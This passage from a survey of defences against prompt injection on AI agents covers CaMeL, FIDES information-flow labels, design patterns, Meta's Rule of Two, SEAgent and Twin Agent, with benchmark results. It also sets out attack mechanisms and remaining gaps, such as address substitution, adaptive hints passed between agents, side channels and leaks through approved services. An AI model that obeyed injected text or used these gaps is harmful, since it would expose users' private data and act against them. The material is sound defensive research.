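| Have the quarantined model extract the address | The seller, because the address comes from the email | The answer must have the form of an email address |
| Send the message to that address | The user for the message, the seller for the address | The policy permits sending only to a trusted address, and otherwise the interpreter asks the user |

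The seller's address is not on the user's list of trusted contacts, so the interpreter shows it to the user, who approves the message. If the email had also contained an order to send the calendar, the interpreter would not have sent it, because the program has no step for that. If injected text had substituted another address, the user could have noticed before the message left.

Because the privileged model writes the program first, it must also know the format of each tool's results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems with several agents, had to add these formats to the tool descriptions. This is a small job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

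#### Results and cost

CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). It completed a much smaller share in later tests with other configurations. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, the competing defence that the paper introduces. Hu and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks when they ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an agent with no defence. They had reduced the privileged model's maximum number of attempts from ten to three to save computing costs, but they put the original result with Gemini 2.5 Flash at only about 35%.

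Several defences that rely on detection or training scored perfectly against fixed attacks but failed against attacks tailored to them. CaMeL has held up better, because rewording an attack helps little when the privileged model never reads it. *AutoDojo* (2026) also tailored attacks to each defence, and those against CaMeL and another design called DRIFT mostly succeeded in fewer than 5% of tests, much like the fixed attacks.

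CaMeL's policies account for much of its lost usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. Measurements of CaMeL's usefulness therefore mean little unless the checks were on.

CaMeL also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), where the agent operated a computer through its screen, output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, largely because the plan had to cover every situation that might arise on screen.

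#### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls which tool calls happen and where data goes, but it does not check whether the data is true, so a false summary can still mislead the user. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. They add that data can escape through side channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a program takes to run. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every meeting in the calendar, the website's owner can count the meetings.

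Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is below a certain amount. If the balance is higher, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret. But anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged can tell that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that closes such gaps, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking is sound. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof shows that labels spread correctly, but developers still have to choose the right labels and policies.

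CaMeL also checks its policies one call at a time, while the program is running. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when the program reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. If the check fails, the model receives an explanation and can repair its plan.

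### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older method of computer security that follows data through a program. Its central rule is that a value inherits the restrictions of everything it was computed from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, express this with sets of people. Let $R(x)$ be the people who may read $x$, and $W(x)$ the people who could have influenced it. If the assistant computes $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

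$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y)$$

Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and anyone who could have influenced either source could have influenced the result.

Suppose the user and a partner share a calendar, $x$, which both can read and edit. The seller's email, $y$, has the user and the seller as readers and the seller as its only writer. The assistant uses both to write a reply, $z$, that proposes a free afternoon. The labels on the reply are

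$$R(z) = \{\text{user}, \text{partner}\} \cap \{\text{user}, \text{seller}\} = \{\text{user}\}$$

$$W(z) = \{\text{user}, \text{partner}\} \cup \{\text{seller}\} = \{\text{user}, \text{partner}, \text{seller}\}$$

Under a strict policy, the assistant cannot send the reply to the seller, even though the user asked it to. The rule prevents the seller from stealing the calendar, but because it also keeps the user from revealing one free afternoon, a practical system needs controlled exceptions.

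Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, base their exceptions on how much information a value can carry. Their system, FIDES, can have a quarantined model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a short list. A choice between five weekdays carries at most

$$\log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

The weekday is enough to arrange a collection but too little to reveal a calendar or contain a new instruction, so a policy can allow it where it would block free text. The seller might still get the assistant to choose the wrong day.

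In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
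|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. Some losses are intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others occur because GPT-4o mishandles the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

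The perfect security result depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted, which would probably make its agent less useful. FIDES also does not prevent an observer from inferring information from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

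### Design patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular jobs and describe six patterns for designing them so that untrusted text cannot trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it.

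| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from ready-made actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about its own document |
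| Dual model | A quarantined model reads the data and a privileged model acts | Distort the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any data, as in CaMeL | Distort the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message after turning it into a request, such as a database query | Influence the request, but not the wording of the final answer |

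Context minimisation is mainly a defence against direct injection. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount, the application looks up the price and removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the patterns with ten case studies but don't measure how well they work. For an email and calendar assistant, they judge that fixing the plan in advance would have little downside, because the sequence of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Costa and colleagues' classification of the AgentDojo tasks supports this. Only 5% of the workspace tasks, which involve email and calendars, require the agent to read data before it can choose its actions. The share is about 43% for Slack and 44% for banking, so fixed plans suit some jobs much better than others.

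### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" on 31 October 2025. According to Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, it draws on the lethal trifecta and on a rule from Google's Chrome team. Under Meta's rule, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
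- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the user's files and sends replies has all three properties, so a person should supervise it. The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because the third property includes actions such as deleting files. But an agent with two properties can still do harm, for example by deleting files after it reads an injected instruction on a web page. The rule is a design guideline, not a mechanism, so it has no attack success rate. It is most useful early in a project, when a developer can still decide not to connect a tool.

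### Access control along the whole path

The January 2026 paper by Ji and colleagues found that some components in earlier designs could act on untrusted text without a further permission check, and that an attacker could sometimes change a detail inside an approved plan. In their smart-home test, such a change replaced the daughter's identification number with the attacker's. Labels alone would not distinguish the false number from the real one, because both arrived in the same message. The system would have to ask the owner or look the number up in a trusted record.

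SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which enforces rules that the agents cannot change. It labels tools, agents and databases by properties such as trustworthiness and sensitivity, and records how information moves between them as a graph. Before each tool call, it compares the path so far with a list of forbidden patterns. One rule blocks any path from an unverified external source to a tool that writes data or runs something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks an untrusted agent from reaching a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent. If a search agent sends a lock agent a request to open the door, SEAgent blocks it because the request began with the search agent.

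SEAgent also deals with instructions that take effect only at the user's next request. It clears the context after each request. When it brings back earlier material, it restores the record of where that material came from.

Attacks succeeded in 39.1% of AgentDojo tests against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. That suggests SEAgent interferes very little with ordinary work, but Ji and colleagues did not report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed. If a developer labelled incoming mail as unverified and sending mail as moderately sensitive, the first rule would block every reply to a stranger. The researchers turned the policies off for the usefulness tests with several agents, so those results don't show how much the policies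 reduce usefulness.

### Twin Agent and short hints

Designs that separate reading from acting have particular trouble when the agent needs untrusted text to do its job. Hu and colleagues tested such a design on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, after injecting instructions into the bug reports. One agent could read the reports and another could edit the code, but the first could not send anything to the second. The pair fixed no bugs because the second agent never learned what was wrong.

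Their alternative, Twin Agent, lets a small amount of text reach the Safe Agent. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and tracks what the Safe Agent is doing. At each step, it can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters (200 on AgentDojo) about what to do next. The software shortens or blocks longer hints, and a detector checks each hint for injected instructions. The table shows the results against fixed attacks, in per cent.

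| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with injections, GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 62.9 | 41.5 | 0.1 |
| DTaP, GPT-5.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| DTaP, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 3.3 |

Twin Agent was about as useful as an undefended agent, although its score on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. At the 100-character limit, it cost about twice as much to run on SWE-bench.

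Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the SWE-bench version. They optimised hints to mislead the Safe Agent, then placed text in the bug reports that told the Explore Agent to pass those hints on. In a single-step test, the Explore Agent did so every time. Over complete tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When the researchers repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack failed every time. They conclude that success was largely a matter of chance, but an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

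The researchers did not optimise the attack over whole tasks because of the cost, and they acknowledge that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. CaMeL is therefore better for an agent that makes payments, where a single successful attack is expensive and the steps are usually predictable. Twin Agent is better for fixing bugs, provided someone reviews the changes before anyone runs them.

### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

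One protection that needs no second model is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and usually less. They also suggest replacing general commands with narrower ones. For instance, a standard file-search command can also run programs on the files it finds, so they would give the agent a tool that only searches. Least privilege cannot prevent an attacker from misusing a permission that the task needs, such as permission to reply to the piano seller.

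A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network connections running code can reach. It is a strong defence when an agent runs code. If MathGPT had run its users' code in a sandbox that did not contain the application's key, the code could not have exposed it. But Tallam and Miller note that a sandbox does not stop the misuse of a permitted function, such as sending email. An agent's output can also be dangerous outside the sandbox, since a coding agent may add a harmful component to a program that the developer later runs elsewhere.

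Limits on outgoing traffic interrupt data theft at its last step, however the attack is worded. Willison recommended in 2023 that an assistant with private data contact only carefully vetted services, and display links and images only from approved addresses. The approved list has to be very strict, because an attacker may be able to collect data from any approved site that lets outsiders read what the agent posts. In EchoLeak, data left through an approved Microsoft service.

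### Human confirmation

An application can ask the user to approve a risky call before making it. Unlike the deceived model, the user hasn't taken the injected text as an instruction and may spot an unfamiliar address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this a reasonable burden for an email assistant on a desktop computer but a much heavier one for a voice assistant. Even a careful user can miss data hidden in a reply in invisible characters, and people without technical training cannot judge most system commands.

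Willison expected confirmation to fail in practice because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If an assistant asks for 40 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about 250 days, on average, before each malicious one. Expertise doesn't reliably protect users either. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

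An application can reduce this fatigue by asking less often. Tallam and Miller propose three levels. The assistant would read low-risk data without asking, request a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files when untrusted data is involved, and require stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. Labels like CaMeL's make the questions more useful by letting the application show that an address came from a stranger's message. SEAgent offers an option to always allow a particular path, which saves time but makes a careless approval permanent.

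### Stages, defences and remaining risks

The table matches each stage of an attack to defences that can interrupt it, including the filters, training and memory safeguards from earlier sections.

| Stage | Defence that interrupts it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Passing only the necessary fields to the model; filters | False information in a permitted field; text that the filter misses |
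| Defence evasion | Rules based on the source of data rather than its wording | Harm within permitted actions; deceiving the person who approves them |
| Execution through tool calls | Training; a plan or program fixed before the model reads any data | Changed values in planned calls |
| Execution of code | A sandbox without secrets or unnecessary network access | Damage inside the sandbox; harmful code that someone later runs outside it |
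| Privilege escalation | Least privilege; a policy check before every tool call | Misuse of permissions that the task requires |
| Persistence | User approval of new memories; records of their sources | False memories that the user approves; documents that a search retrieves again |
| Spread to other agents and users | Access rules that cover the whole path; detectors for self-copying text | Spread through systems that do not keep the labels |
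| Exfiltration | Labels that limit who may read data; a short list of approved destinations | Leaks through approved services, side channels or replies the user requested |
| Irreversible actions | Confirmation that shows the exact action and the source of its details | Approval by a tired or deceived user |
| False answers | Checking against a source the attacker does not control | Deception where no such source exists |
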